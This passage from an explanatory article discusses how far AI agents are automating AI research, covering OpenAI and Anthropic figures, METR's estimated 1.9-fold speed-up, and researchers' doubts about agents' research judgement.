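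Some research questions have no score even after the experiment has finished, such as whether an odd result deserves a month of work, whether a benchmark still measures what matters, or whether to abandon a line of research. It may take years to tell whether an answer was right. Neither AgentRxiv nor Anthropic's experiment required agents to make such decisions. In both, people chose the problem, models, data and measure before the first agent started.

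OpenAI's figures come from real work, but they don't test such decisions either. The company says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up. When it sorted the agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share. That measure probably understates planning, because a decision that redirects a project may take one paragraph and the resulting code thousands of lines.

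Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to capturing whole pieces of work: the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led". Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data-processing system, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure, and a broad task is still much smaller than a research programme.

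METR has tried to measure AI's effect on overall progress. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past (range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up. This was not a controlled experiment, and the gains may not extend to work with less clear goals. Grendel1209 argues that the OpenAI data contradict the estimate, because a similar speed-up should have been visible there. But the number of experiments could stay level while their quality improved, so the levelling-off alone doesn't refute METR's estimate.

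In interviews for the November report, people at OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. They credited humans with the sample of ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered. But they said that Codex had helped produce key insights for the initial training of the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

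If agents catch up with researchers in judgement, the reason may be better training rather than documents. Anthropic suggests that better methods for learning from a weak teacher could help train agents to evaluate work that is hard to score, such as deciding the scope of a research project. Every new instance would then start with better general judgement, but it would still have to learn from the project's records which ideas had failed there and why.
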